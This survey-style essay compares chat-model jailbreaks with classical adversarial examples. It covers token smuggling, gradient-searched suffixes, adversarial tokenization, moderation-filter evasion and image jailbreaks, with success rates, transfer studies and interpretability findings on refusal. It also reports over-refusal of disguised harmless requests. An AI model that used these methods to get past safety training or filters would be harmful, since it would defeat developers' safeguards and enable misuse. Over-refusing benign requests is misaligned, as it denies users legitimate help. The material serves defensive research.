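A successful token-smuggling jailbreak counts as an unrestricted adversarial example if the developers' policy is the standard for correct behavior. Let o(P) be what the developers want the assistant to do with a prompt, either "answer" or "refuse", and let f(P) be what it does. For a successful smuggled question about penguins, o(P′) is "refuse" and f(P′) is "answer". The two differ, as the definition requires, but the developers decide the correct output instead of the people who label pictures. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) follows this broad usage in treating universal jailbreaks, which work when added to almost any harmful question, as a class of adversarial attack.

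Little follows from this, however, because the broad definition also covers role-play, persuasion and lies about the user's age, as long as someone uses them to make a model break its rules. Findings about small changes to pictures do not necessarily apply to everything else called an adversarial example. For example, the guarantee that Song and colleagues got around did not extend even to other pictures of digits.

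A smuggled request is not an adversarial example under the classical definition, because it meets only some of the conditions. The model correctly refuses the plain question, and the developers want the same response to the disguised version. But the disguised version need not be within a small distance of the original, and the model has not mistaken the request for a different one. The definitions don't settle whether the two attacks have a common cause, so researchers have to study the models to find out.

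### The attacker's goal in NIST's taxonomy

In their 2025 taxonomy for the US standards institute, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker wants to achieve. For predictive systems such as image classifiers, they list three goals:

- an availability breakdown, which keeps other people from using the system
- an integrity violation, which makes the system perform its task wrongly, in a way that suits the attacker
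- a privacy compromise, which reveals restricted information, such as training data

They file evasion attacks, the kind that use adversarial examples, under integrity violations.

For generative systems such as chat models, Vassilev and colleagues keep these three goals and add misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use. They define a jailbreak as a prompt meant to get around restrictions on the model's output, which puts it in this category. Under this definition, the owner's restrictions are the standard, and there is no need to specify which outputs are harmful. According to Vassilev and colleagues, attackers often use the same techniques whatever the restriction is, so one can classify the techniques without listing what each developer forbids.

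The two goals have separate headings but are not sharply distinct. If a developer intends a model to refuse certain requests, a jailbreak makes the model act against its intended purpose, which is close to the definition of an integrity violation. The categories are easier to tell apart by who is at risk. Vassilev and colleagues discuss integrity with a focus on people who rely on a system's output and whose trust an attacker exploits. In a typical misuse case, the attacker is the user, gets an accurate answer, and may use it to harm someone else.

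The techniques also overlap. Vassilev and colleagues note that some attacks on chat models use gradients to search for effective prompts, much like attacks on classifiers, and they trace some of these methods to *HotFlip*. They list token smuggling separately, among the manual methods. Yet their example of the word drawn in keyboard characters to get past a chatbot's refusal appears in the chapter on predictive systems, where they use it to show how hard it is to define adversarial examples for text.

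## Attacks that fit both definitions or neither

An adversarial example causes a network to misinterpret its input, whereas token smuggling works when a model interprets a disguised request correctly but fails to refuse it. Four kinds of attack are hard to place under these definitions. They differ in what the attacker changes, what stays the same and what mistake the network makes.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What stays fixed | What goes wrong |
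|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | The text after the request | The request itself | The chat model complies |
| Adversarial tokenization | The division of the text into tokens | Every character of the text | The chat model complies |
| Disguise that beats a filter | The form of the request | What the request asks for | The filter labels the request harmless |
| Altered image | The pixels of an accompanying picture | The written request | The chat model complies |

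### Adversarial suffixes

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) left the request unchanged and added a string after it. With the toy assistant, the user would ask in plain words where penguins nest, then add a string that looks mostly like gibberish. A program searches for this string on a model whose weights the attacker has, using gradients to identify changes that look promising, much as in *HotFlip*.

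The search needs a number to improve. For Athalye's cat, that number was the probability of "guacamole". A question about penguins has many possible answers, and the attacker can't know in advance how the model would word its own. Zou and colleagues therefore aim only at the start of the reply. They look for a suffix s that makes this loss small:

L(s) = −log p(agreeing first phrase | request followed by s)

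The phrase expresses agreement to help and also restates the request. Without the restatement, the search could settle on a suffix that tells the assistant to forget the question and tell a joke, which would also get a "Sure". Once a reply opens with agreement, the model usually goes on to answer. In the talk *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Kolter (2023), one of the paper's authors, explains that a single suffix works for many requests and that each reply suits its own request. The model has therefore interpreted the request correctly.

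A suffix is therefore not a classical adversarial example, although attackers find it in much the same way. The attacker doesn't have to limit the change to preserve a correct label, and, as Zou and colleagues note, people can nearly always see a replaced token. A suffix isn't token smuggling either, because the word "penguins" still appears in plain English and a simple word list would block the message.

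The suffix attack most closely resembles the agreeable opening that Wei and colleagues tested, in which the user tells the model to begin by agreeing. Parts of some suffixes read like garbled versions of that instruction. On GPT-4, asking for an agreeable opening worked on 13.1 per cent of requests, while the better of two suffixes that the search found on Vicuna, a small open model, worked on 34.5 per cent.

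The GPT-4 result came from transfer, since nobody outside OpenAI had the weights. The researchers searched for suffixes on small open models, then used them on commercial ones. Counting a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked, they succeeded on 86.6 per cent of requests with GPT-3.5, 46.9 per cent with GPT-4 and 2.1 per cent with Claude 2. Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on ChatGPT's replies, which may explain why OpenAI's models were so vulnerable.

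A suffix, like a disguise, can make a request too hard for the model to understand. Joining three suffixes raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 from 47.4 to 79.6 per cent but lowered it on GPT-4 from 29.1 to 24.2 per cent. GPT-4 more often failed to understand the longer message and asked what the user meant.

Suffixes copied from other models have since become much less effective. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, gave each attack 15 tries at each of 100 harmful requests. The method of Zou and colleagues succeeded on 99 per cent of the requests with GPT-3.5, compared with 56 per cent for the plain requests. The figures were 15 and 7 per cent with GPT-4o, and 2 and 5 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4, a difference of three requests. Not all search-based attacks rely on suffixes, however, and another method in this group did much better against Claude Sonnet 4. Two of the four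 attacks that disguised the request did far better than the method of Zou and colleagues on both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, though they had 36 tries instead of 15. The other two never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.

Transfer tests can make a model look safer than it is, because an attacker who has the weights can search on the model itself. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with three open models in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*. According to a judge model, the attacks succeeded 62.6 per cent of the time on a model with half a billion weights, 39.9 per cent on one with a billion and 4.0 per cent on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers attribute the decline to size, but the three models also come from different developers and differ in their training. The researchers kept the search short to save computation, so the 4.0 per cent may partly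 reflect a weak search.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found a similar barrier to transfer in prompt injection. They placed optimized strings around an instruction hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Strings that worked on a small Qwen model kept part of their effect on larger Qwen models, where they succeeded 22 to 36 per cent of the time, but they succeeded less than 2 per cent of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one comparison, a search that picked replacements at random did about as well as one that used gradients (roughly 33 per cent for random search and 25 per cent for gradients). If this also holds for jailbreaks, whether an attack uses gradients is a poor test of whether it is an adversarial example.

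### Adversarial tokenization

A suffix reaches the model as text, and the tokenizer splits it in the usual way. Geh and colleagues change only how the text is split. For the word "penguin", their attack might give Llama 3 the tokens [peng, uin] instead of the canonical [p, enguin].

They measure how far a tokenization is from the canonical one with an edit distance, which counts the tokens that must be inserted to turn the canonical version into the new one. Removing tokens adds nothing to the distance. The canonical tokenization of "penguin" is [p, enguin], so the distance to [peng, uin] is 2, because both tokens are new. The distance to seven single letters is 6, because the canonical version already has the "p". The measure depends on direction, so the distance from single letters back to [p, enguin] is only 1, because "enguin" is the only token inserted.

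With v* for the canonical tokenization of a text x, the tokenizations within distance k form a set much like the allowed changes to a picture:

C(x) = { v : v spells x and d(v*, v) ≤ k }

The text stays the same at any distance, so unlike the image bound, the limit k isn't needed to preserve the correct label. The distance is useful because it tracks how well the model still interprets the text.

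To measure that, Geh and colleagues gave three small open models 15 multiple-choice questions, such as the capital of France, and sampled 128 tokenizations at each distance from the canonical one. Accuracy fell gradually as the distance grew. The test was small, but Zheng, Liu and Ahia (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, found much the same on 20 benchmarks. Instruction-tuned models kept up to 93.4 per cent of their normal performance with random tokenizations and 90.8 per cent when every character was a separate token. The models treated the unusual tokenizations as if they contained misspellings.

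Zheng and colleagues also found that stronger models were generally more robust. But *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that robustness varied strikingly between languages and tasks and did not depend on model strength alone. The effect on safety has so far been shown only in English.

Refusal weakened as the distance grew. For one malicious request, Geh and colleagues sampled 16 tokenizations at each distance and generated 32 replies to each. They scored the replies with Souly and colleagues' StrongREJECT, which gives zero to refusals and useless answers. Scores tended to be lowest for the canonical tokenization. In Llama 3, they rose with distance and then fell, as they do when disguises become too heavy to read. In OLMo 2, they seemed to keep rising, perhaps because that model retains the meaning better.

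Random sampling finds effective tokenizations slowly, so the researchers also searched for ones that made the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing, as is done with suffixes. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores, from 0 to 1, on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests compiled by Zou and colleagues. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to find text to add before and after the request, and FFA puts the request in fixed deceptive templates.

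| Attack | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| Adversarial suffix | 0.073 | 0.170 | 0.044 |
| AutoDAN | 0.060 | 0.429 | 0.239 |
| FFA | 0.022 | 0.109 | 0.447 |
| Adversarial tokenization | 0.275 | 0.150 | 0.214 |
| AutoDAN and adversarial tokenization | 0.099 | 0.390 | 0.670 |

Changing the tokenization alone raised the score on every model, but it was the strongest single attack only on Llama 3. On Gemma 2, both suffixes and AutoDAN scored higher. The comparison may understate how well suffixes work, because their search ran for a fifth as many rounds as in the main tests by Zou and colleagues. These scores are not success rates, because an average of 0.275 could come from a few detailed answers or from many poor ones.

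Combining attacks helped on OLMo 2 but hurt on Llama 3, where the tokenization attack worked better alone than with any of the other three methods. Geh and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's safety training covered known jailbreaks. If so, the text the other methods add would make a refusal more likely.

Their explanation for the attack as a whole closely resembles mismatched generalization. Pretraining attaches a word's meaning to many of its possible tokenizations, but the much smaller amount of safety training doesn't extend refusal to as many of them.

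Of the four attacks, this one comes closest to meeting both definitions. The model understands the request and fails to refuse it, which meets the condition for smuggling, written r(P′) = r(P). If the developers' policy determines the correct response, the attack also has the form of a classical adversarial example, because its distance from the original can be measured and the correct response cannot have changed. But the attackers don't require the distance to be small, and larger distances often work better. The attack also doesn't disguise anything in the ordinary sense, because a filter that searches the text for "penguin" finds it.

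The attack works only if the attacker can feed tokens directly to the model. A service can prevent it by accepting only text, or by converting incoming tokens back into text and retokenizing them. Geh and colleagues caution that this conversion can lose information, because some vocabularies contain different tokens that spell the same string.

### Filters that mislabel a readable request

An input filter gives text a label, so it can make the same kind of mistake as an image classifier. Suppose the toy assistant's filter sorts messages into "about penguins" and "not about penguins". It labels the plain question correctly. When the user splits the word, the question is still about penguins, but the filter labels it "not about penguins". With g for the filter and o for the correct label, the attack satisfies

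g(x) = o(x) = o(x′) ≠ g(x′)

This is the classical condition without the bound on the size of the change. The chat model behind the filter reassembles the word and interprets the question correctly. So the same message is an adversarial example for the filter, at least in the unrestricted sense, and a smuggled request for the chat model.

The correct label is also less open to dispute here than when a chat model answers a question it should have declined. Whether a message is about penguins is a matter of fact, and even someone who finds the ban silly would agree that the filter mislabeled the message. Real filters usually sort messages into harmful and harmless, so the correct label again depends on the developers' policy.

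The chat model here plays the same role as the person who still sees a cat in Athalye's altered picture. The attack therefore requires two systems that interpret the same input differently, and a disguise that neither system can interpret does not help the attacker.

Attackers can search for such mistakes directly. Kolter describes applying the suffix method to Llama Guard, a moderation model from Meta, on the day Meta announced it. The team found a string that made the model label a harmful request as safe. Of the attacks on language models in this section, this one is the most similar to Athalye's cat, because it uses the same kind of gradient-based search to produce a wrong label.

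Geh and colleagues tested two moderation models with tokenizations they had found for chat models and had not tuned against the moderation models. On all three sets of requests, both moderation models missed more harmful requests than they did with canonical tokenization. An attacker who could submit tokens directly might therefore weaken both a chat model's safeguards and its moderation filter with the same tokenization.

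One of the two filters already missed more than half of the plain requests in every set. Geh and colleagues attribute this to the filter's general tendency to label questions as safe. Those misses are not adversarial examples under the classical definition, which requires the classifier to get the original right. Only the additional misses result from the attack, so a filter's total miss rate can greatly overstate the attack's effect.

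In several of the tests, adding a suffix or deceptive template to a request made a filter more likely to catch it. Text that helps to overcome a chat model's refusal can evidently lead a separate classifier to flag the request. An attack's success against a model without a filter is therefore a poor guide to its success against a service that has one.

### Images that make a model comply

A vision-language model accepts pictures along with text. In a common design, one network turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a connecting part converts these into a form the language model can process alongside its tokens. An attacker can change the picture's pixels without changing the written request. Pixels, unlike tokens, can be changed in small steps, which is why gradients are so effective against image classifiers.

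Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) compared the two routes in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, a month before the suffix paper appeared. They tried to make models produce toxic phrases and used a program to check whether the phrase appeared in the reply. The best existing text attack succeeded only 8 per cent of the time on Vicuna, even when it could choose 30 tokens.

Either Vicuna was robust or the attacks were too weak to show that it wasn't. To find out which, the researchers built tests that were known to have a solution. Using GPT-2, an older and smaller model, they searched short inputs by brute force until they found some that produced a very unlikely output. They then tested whether the attacks could find an input with the same effect. The better attack succeeded in 11.1 per cent of cases, and in 30.6 per cent when it could use ten times as many tokens. Since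 the attacks usually missed solutions that existed, their failure on Vicuna was not evidence that it was robust.

The image attack succeeded every time on every model tested, including Mini GPT-4 and LLaVA. The researchers used projected gradient descent, as Mądry and colleagues had for image classifiers, and needed to change the starting image only slightly. They inferred that some inputs can defeat safety training, and conjectured that a better search would find them in text as well. Zou and colleagues soon confirmed this with their suffixes.

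The attack uses the same method and small changes as a classical attack, but the model's mistake is different. Each picture began as random noise, so it had no correct label for the model to miss. Carlini and colleagues set no tight bound on the change and reported its size only to show how easy the attack was, adding that there was "no inherent reason" to keep it small. The picture works more like a suffix made of pixels, because it contains no request itself and makes the model comply with the request in the text.

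This differs from a picture that only shows the words "Where do penguins nest?". The model has to read those words to learn what the user wants, so the picture is a disguise and the attack is token smuggling in the wide sense. The name "image jailbreak" covers both kinds of attack.

An optimized picture usually works only on the models the attacker optimized it against. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 40 open models. A picture optimized against one model always jailbroke that model, and one optimized against eight jailbroke all eight. These pictures had little or no effect on other models, even those that shared a vision network or language model with the attacked ones.

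Schaeffer and colleagues found transfer only between very similar models. When they gave one model extra training data, pictures made for the original partly worked on the new version. The pictures raised a judge model's score for harmful and helpful answers from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with about 87.5 per cent on the original. Pictures made by attacking eight close relatives of a model at once worked on that model nearly as well as a direct attack. The researchers stress that their failure to find pictures that transfer widely does not show that none exist.

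This is puzzling because adversarial pictures often transfer between image classifiers, and suffixes had transferred between chat models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* proposes that an attack transfers if it changes data that all the models share, but usually doesn't if it changes a model's internal representation of the data.

The argument starts with a network that turns an input x into a list of H internal numbers, φ(x), and computes its output as w · φ(x), a weighted sum. A second network computes exactly the same outputs but stores its internal numbers in rotated form, with a rotation Q and weights adjusted to compensate. Any change to x has the same effect on both networks, because their outputs agree for every input. If the attacker instead adds a change δ to the internal numbers, the outputs shift by

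w · δ in the first network and w · (Qδ) in the second.

For a random rotation, the second shift is usually tiny and is as likely to go the wrong way as the right way. If δ is the most damaging change of its length for the first network, the average size of its effect on the second network is about √(2/(πH)) times the size of its effect on the first. With H = 4,096 internal numbers, that is a little over 1 per cent.

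Experiments fit this account. Ten image classifiers with the same design, trained from different random starting points, shared weaknesses to pixel changes but largely not to changes made inside the network. Suffixes found on two vision-language models transferred to some of 14 others, with success rates from 0 to 100 per cent.

However, this account explains the image jailbreaks only if a picture counts as a change to the model's internals, even though every model receives the same pixels. The paper's defense is that many vision-language models are language models with a vision network attached afterwards, so text is their native data and a picture acts more like a direct change to their internal numbers. This is plausible for the models tested, but less so for a model trained on text and pictures together from the start.

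*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) says that earlier optimized pictures are highly model-specific and often fail after minor changes to a model's design. Newer attacks try to overcome this limitation, and the paper's own method aims for a single picture that works across requests and models. Hand-made pictures that disguise a request are less tied to one model, but the attacker needs a new one for each request.

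## What the two attacks have in common

Adversarial examples and disguised requests both expose a model that responds differently to two inputs it should treat alike. The original and altered cat pictures look the same to a person, and the plain and split penguin questions mean the same. If x ~ x′ means that two inputs are equivalent in the relevant sense, each attack finds a pair for which

x ~ x′ but f(x) ≠ f(x′)

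The function f gives the label for a classifier, and for a chat model it can record whether the reply is safe. Mathematicians call a function invariant if it gives equivalent inputs the same output.

A model can be invariant and still be wrong, like a classifier that labels every picture "cat" or an assistant that answers every penguin question in any form. In both attacks, the model handles one of the two inputs correctly, so its different response to the other is a fault.

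This description fits token smuggling better than it fits jailbreaks in general. Requesting a scene in which a zookeeper lectures a visitor is different from asking the plain question, so a model need not treat the two alike. Adversarial suffixes are a borderline case because a gibberish suffix doesn't change what the request means, but some suffixes read like a garbled instruction to agree.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Align in Depth*, suggest why both image classifiers and chat models fail. AlexNet, an early image classifier, can receive 256^(224×224×3) different pictures, a number with more than 362,000 digits. The number of possible prompts also grows exponentially with their length. No training set can cover so many inputs, so the model has to generalise and will sometimes get it wrong. Zhang and colleagues also compare refusal to classification, because a chat model decides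 whether to refuse almost at once. Their argument explains why errors exist but not where to find them. For example, it doesn't explain why GPT-4 refused harmful requests in Italian but answered them in Zulu.

### Structural safety generalization

Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, turn equality of meaning into a definition. A system M has strong structural safety generalization if a safe response to one input guarantees a safe response to every input with the same meaning:

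if x ~ x′ and M(x) is safe, then M(x′) is safe

Since no universal measure of meaning exists, researchers can define two inputs as equivalent if a stated transformation turns one into the other, such as translating a text, spreading it over several messages or putting it in a picture. The transformation must reasonably preserve the meaning and must not change whether the request is harmful. It links each input in one set to exactly one input in another, so researchers can test the two as a pair.

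Much of what Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalization fits this definition, including translation, ciphers and payload splitting. One exception is a request for text from a website that the model saw in pretraining but that safety training didn't cover, because no plain request has the same meaning. Under this definition, another possible remedy besides more safety training is to convert equivalent inputs into a common form, as Broomfield and colleagues do with a guardrail that rewrites prompts.

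Their test on text used 4,136 harmful instructions, each disguised by swapping some words for others. The six variants of each instruction differed in whether the answer was requested in a cipher, Welsh or Tamil, and in whether the text was delivered in one message or over several. They used the resulting 24,816 prompts to test eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, none newer than 2024.

On average, 21.0 per cent of the single-message attacks succeeded, compared with 24.1 per cent of those spread over several messages. Some individual results differed much more, in both directions. With answers in Welsh, attacks on a preview version of GPT-4 succeeded 58 per cent of the time in one message and 4 per cent over several. Of the attacks that succeeded against Claude 3 Opus, 41.7 per cent worked only over several messages and 8.3 per cent only in one.

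These figures are hard to interpret for two reasons. A reply scored zero whether the model refused the request or failed to decode it, so the fall from 58 to 4 per cent may partly reflect GPT-4's failures to decode. Replies also vary between tries, so some attacks would succeed in only one of two tries even with the same form. The results for Opus favour one form, which chance would not do, but the error margins for that model are wide.

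Invariance also failed for harmless requests. When Broomfield and colleagues disguised such requests in pictures, Claude Sonnet refused 69 per cent of them. The unusual form itself evidently affected whether the model refused.

Broomfield and colleagues argue that their attacks are easier to explain than pixel changes. Anyone can understand "translate the prompt to Welsh", but it is hard to describe the pixel changes that make a classifier label a cat as guacamole. In a narrower version of their problem, they require attacks to be explainable in this way and to work on several models and for many different requests.

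The set of equivalent inputs is easier to define for images than for text. For an image, it is every picture within the perturbation bound of the original, but nobody has a simple definition of all the text that means the same as "Where do penguins nest?"

### Transfer between models

Both attacks often work on more than one model. For image classifiers, Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to faint patterns that networks share when they learn from similar data.

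Disguises can transfer for a simpler reason. A Zulu translation doesn't have to be computed on a particular model, so it works on any model that reads Zulu but has not learned to refuse in it. If this is the reason, transfer should fail wherever a developer has trained the model to refuse requests in that disguise. Broomfield and colleagues found such a case with plain translations into Welsh and Tamil. Two Gemini models resisted all of them, while GPT-4o complied with 24 per cent of the Welsh requests and GPT-4o Mini with 28 per cent of the Tamil ones.

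Adversarial suffixes seem to need more than a shared gap to transfer between models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* found signs that suffixes transferred better between vision-language models built on the same language model, whereas sharing a vision network made little difference. The paper also attacked language models with lists of internal numbers in place of tokens. These attacks jailbroke the model they were made for but rarely affected any other, even though the other models had weaknesses of their own.

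In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) investigated what causes jailbreaks to transfer among 20 open models. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, then sampled ten replies from each model to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts. They measured a prompt's strength against one model by the average StrongREJECT score of that model's replies. They counted the prompt as a success against another model if that model's highest-scoring reply scored at least 0.5.

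They measured the similarity of two models with harmless prompts only. For each of 10,000 prompts, they found the 100 others that the model represented most similarly, and recorded these pairs of neighbours as a set G. The similarity of two models is the overlap of their sets:

similarity = |G₁ ∩ G₂| / |G₁ ∪ G₂|

If both models place a question about penguins near the same hundred questions, that question counts fully toward the overlap. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength against one predicted its success against the other. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, but no highly similar pair showed weak transfer.

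Angell and colleagues tested whether similarity causes transfer by training one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also trained it on its own earlier refusals to preserve its ability to refuse. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong against the imitating model then worked better on the model it had imitated, even though the imitating model had never been trained on the other's responses to harmful requests. The researchers conclude that gaps in safety training are only part of the explanation, and that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent text.

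The experiment is good evidence that representations matter, but less clear evidence against the gap account. Safety training supplies examples of what to refuse, and the model's representations determine which other inputs count as similar to those examples. So two models that group prompts alike would fail to refuse requests in the same unfamiliar forms. The 33 methods also include jailbreaks other than disguises, so the overall result may not hold for disguises alone. Because the researchers counted only prompts that were strong against the imitating model, the set of prompts could also change during training.

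### Evidence from inside the models

If all jailbreaks had one internal cause, a detector trained on some of them should recognise the rest. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), with 10,800 jailbreak attempts by 35 methods on five open models. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict whether an attempt would succeed, using the model's internal numbers at the last token of the prompt.

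When the training data included every method, the probes were right more than 80 per cent of the time for three of the models and at least 70 per cent for the other two (guessing would give 50 per cent). The researchers then took the ten most successful methods and left one at a time out of the training data. Average accuracy on the omitted method was usually below 70 per cent, and many probes did worse than guessing. The probes transferred well only for a Mistral model without specific safety training.

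Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreak methods exploit different features. These features influence whether the model complies, because shifting its activations in the direction that a probe associated with jailbreak success made it comply more often, and shifting them the opposite way made it comply less. The researchers acknowledge that the methods may also share a universal feature in a form their probes could not detect.

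Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. For each type of jailbreak, they averaged the difference between a model's internal numbers for the jailbreak version of a request and for the plain version:

v = average of [ h(jailbreak version) − h(plain version) ]

They then subtracted the vector for one type of jailbreak while the model processed successful jailbreaks of every type. On Vicuna 13B, the vector from payload splitting cut the success rate from 100 per cent to about 1 per cent, and the vector from nonsense suffixes found by gradient search cut it to zero. A random vector of the same length left it at 66 per cent. The suffix vector therefore also worked against role-play, and the payload-splitting vector also worked against suffixes.

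The vectors share a weaker signal of harm. When Ball and colleagues removed that component from the vectors and repeated the test on Vicuna 13B, the average success rate after correction rose from 2 to 48 per cent. The vectors still did better than random ones, so they share something else too. In another model, MPT 7B, removing the component made almost no difference.

The two studies are compatible if different attacks produce the same final change in the model through different earlier steps. Each vector points from a plain request, which the model refuses, to a jailbreak version, which it answers. Subtracting the vector moves the model back towards refusal, however the attack moved it away. The fact that the same correction works on different attacks is therefore evidence that they share a last step, while the poor transfer of the probes suggests that the earlier steps differ.

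In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence of separate routes. They measured two signals in Llama 3.1 8B, one for recognising harm and one for refusing, just before the reply and while the model was writing it. The table shows the results for successful attacks.

| Attack | Harm signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
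| Role-play | present | suppressed | strong |
| Rewording by another model | suppressed | present | strong |
| Request hidden in computer code | suppressed | suppressed | moderate |

The request hidden in code is the closest of the three to token smuggling. Before replying, the model represented it much like a harmless prompt, and signs of harm appeared only as it wrote the answer. Such signals may not predict how the model will respond, however, because it complied with the reworded requests even though its refusal signal was active.

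*Between the Bars* reports that prompts containing gradient-based suffixes lie far outside the text the model is used to, even compared with prompts of very similar meaning. A program can tell the two groups apart from the numbers they produce inside the model, without any labelled examples. Yet the suffixes change the model in a structured way, and the researchers were able to imitate this effect to make the model produce harmful text without a jailbreak. They describe these attacks as bugs that induce features, whereas Ilyas and colleagues held that adversarial examples are features, not bugs. A Zulu translation, unlike a suffix, is ordinary text of a kind that pretraining includes.

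The shared last step is easier to see in translated requests. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 14 languages in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9 per cent of harmful requests in English and 82.9 per cent in Yoruba. The researchers took the refusal direction from Chinese, German or Thai prompts and removed it from the model's calculations. Compliance rose to around 90 per cent or more in nearly every language, so one mechanism appears to produce refusals in all of them. That mechanism fails in some languages because the model separates harmful from harmless requests less clearly in them. Aziz and colleagues likewise found a usable but weaker signal of harm in rare languages.

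Separability is weaker evidence when the comparison is between jailbreaks and ordinary prompts. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) reports that the two can be told apart by the internal activations of several open models, including base models that had never learned to refuse. In a base model, the difference cannot come from a refusal being overcome, and may reflect only the unusual wording of jailbreaks. The paper does not treat separability in a layer as proof that the layer causes the jailbreak.

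Studies also disagree about how easy it is to detect harm once a model has begun a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues report that harmful and harmless content become harder to tell apart as the answer grows, while Chua and colleagues find clear signs of harm in the first 32 tokens. Some of the disagreement may come from where researchers look. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, for example, the signs were clear at an inserted marker but faint in the words of the answer.

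The evidence suggests that suffixes, role-play, hidden code and rare languages affect a chat model in different ways before it replies, but that most of them leave the signals that normally lead to refusal too weak to cause one. Chat models therefore have a common weakness, which image classifiers don't share because they don't refuse requests.

### Cognition attacks and generalization attacks

In *A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks*, the AI researcher Jacob Pfau argues that neither of the two usual terms refers to a single problem, and proposes classifying attacks by cause instead of by name.

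Cognition attacks exploit the specific circuits inside a model. These circuits are useful on normal inputs, but an attacker who can choose from a very large space of inputs can find one that combines them harmfully. Pfau's examples are optimized suffixes, Base64 encodings and attacks that steer the model's activations.

Generalization attacks exploit situations where training did not establish what the model should do. The toy assistant was trained on ordinary penguin questions, each followed by a refusal. Suppose a user tells it that someone will hurt them unless they find out where penguins nest. The training examples do not determine the right response to this, so the assistant might answer without any circuit malfunctioning.

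The division can be tested. Pfau expects more ordinary training data to reduce generalization attacks steadily, but is unsure how it would affect cognition attacks. Rewording or filtering the input should help against many cognition attacks, because it changes the particular string they depend on. It should not help against the threatened user's story, which stays the same however it is worded.

Pfau groups Base64 with suffixes but gives no specific argument for doing so. This conflicts with the account of Wei and colleagues, who trace Base64's success to a gap in safety training, which would make it a generalization attack. Base64 text and suffixes are both strange strings that people cannot read, which could support the grouping. But a suffix must be found by searching, usually with a model's gradients, while Base64 is a public standard that is the same for every model and request.

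Studies of internal mechanisms have not settled the matter. Ball and colleagues left Base64 out of their comparison, so it does not show whether an encoding resembles a suffix more than it resembles payload splitting. Many small open models are also unsuitable for the test. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) dropped Llama 3.1 8B from its Base64 trials because the model could not decode the text. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), Base64 succeeded at most 1.5 per cent of the time on any of five open models, but a low rate can mean either that a model refuses the request or that it cannot decode it.

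*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) used probes to detect harmful requests written in simple ciphers. When a Llama 3.1 model could not read the ciphers, the probes scored a harmful request above a harmless one only about 60 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. After further training taught the model to read them, the figure rose to 98.85 per cent, close to the 99.90 per cent for plain text. The harm in an encoded request is therefore detectable inside a model that can decode it. This fits the account of Wei and colleagues, though it does not rule out a malfunction between understanding and refusal.

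Researchers could use extra safety training to decide between the two explanations. Rewording the requests would not help, because both explanations predict that a model will refuse a request once it is decoded into plain English. The researchers would start with an open model that reads Base64 well, which they can check with harmless questions. They would train copies of it to refuse increasing numbers of encoded harmful requests while still answering encoded harmless ones, so that no copy could succeed by refusing everything encoded. They would train other copies on equal numbers of requests with suffixes attached. They would then attack every copy with new requests, allowing as many tries at varying the encoded prompts as at finding new suffixes, and count only replies to requests that the model had understood.

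If Wei and colleagues are right, refusal of encoded requests should rise steadily with the number of training examples and hold for new requests. If Base64 is the same kind of attack as suffixes, training should block the prompts it included in both groups of copies, but a new search should keep finding others that work. The researchers should run the test both with and without a request for an encoded answer, because most of Base64's success against GPT-4 in 2023 depended on the answer being encoded too. Both explanations might be partly right, with a gap in training accounting for the encoded question and something closer to Pfau's malfunction accounting for the encoded reply.

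Existing results somewhat favor Wei and colleagues' view. Training ChatGPT on safety examples in several languages reduced its unsafe answers to translated requests, and Base64 attacks almost stopped working on GPT-4 within months. However, OpenAI did not disclose what it had changed, and a new input filter would have had the same effect as better training.

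## Which defences carry over from image classifiers to chat models

Defences designed for image classifiers carry over to chat models only in part, and they usually work better against adversarial suffixes than against disguised requests. Small random changes tend to break a suffix, as they do an image perturbation, but a split or translated question keeps its meaning when a few letters change. Some of the best results for chat models come from checking the answer, because an answer about penguins is recognisable however the user disguised the question. This check is of little use with an image classifier, since the label "guacamole" looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

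A model could resist every jailbreak by refusing every request, so an attack success rate means little without knowing how many harmless requests the defence blocks.

### Adversarial training

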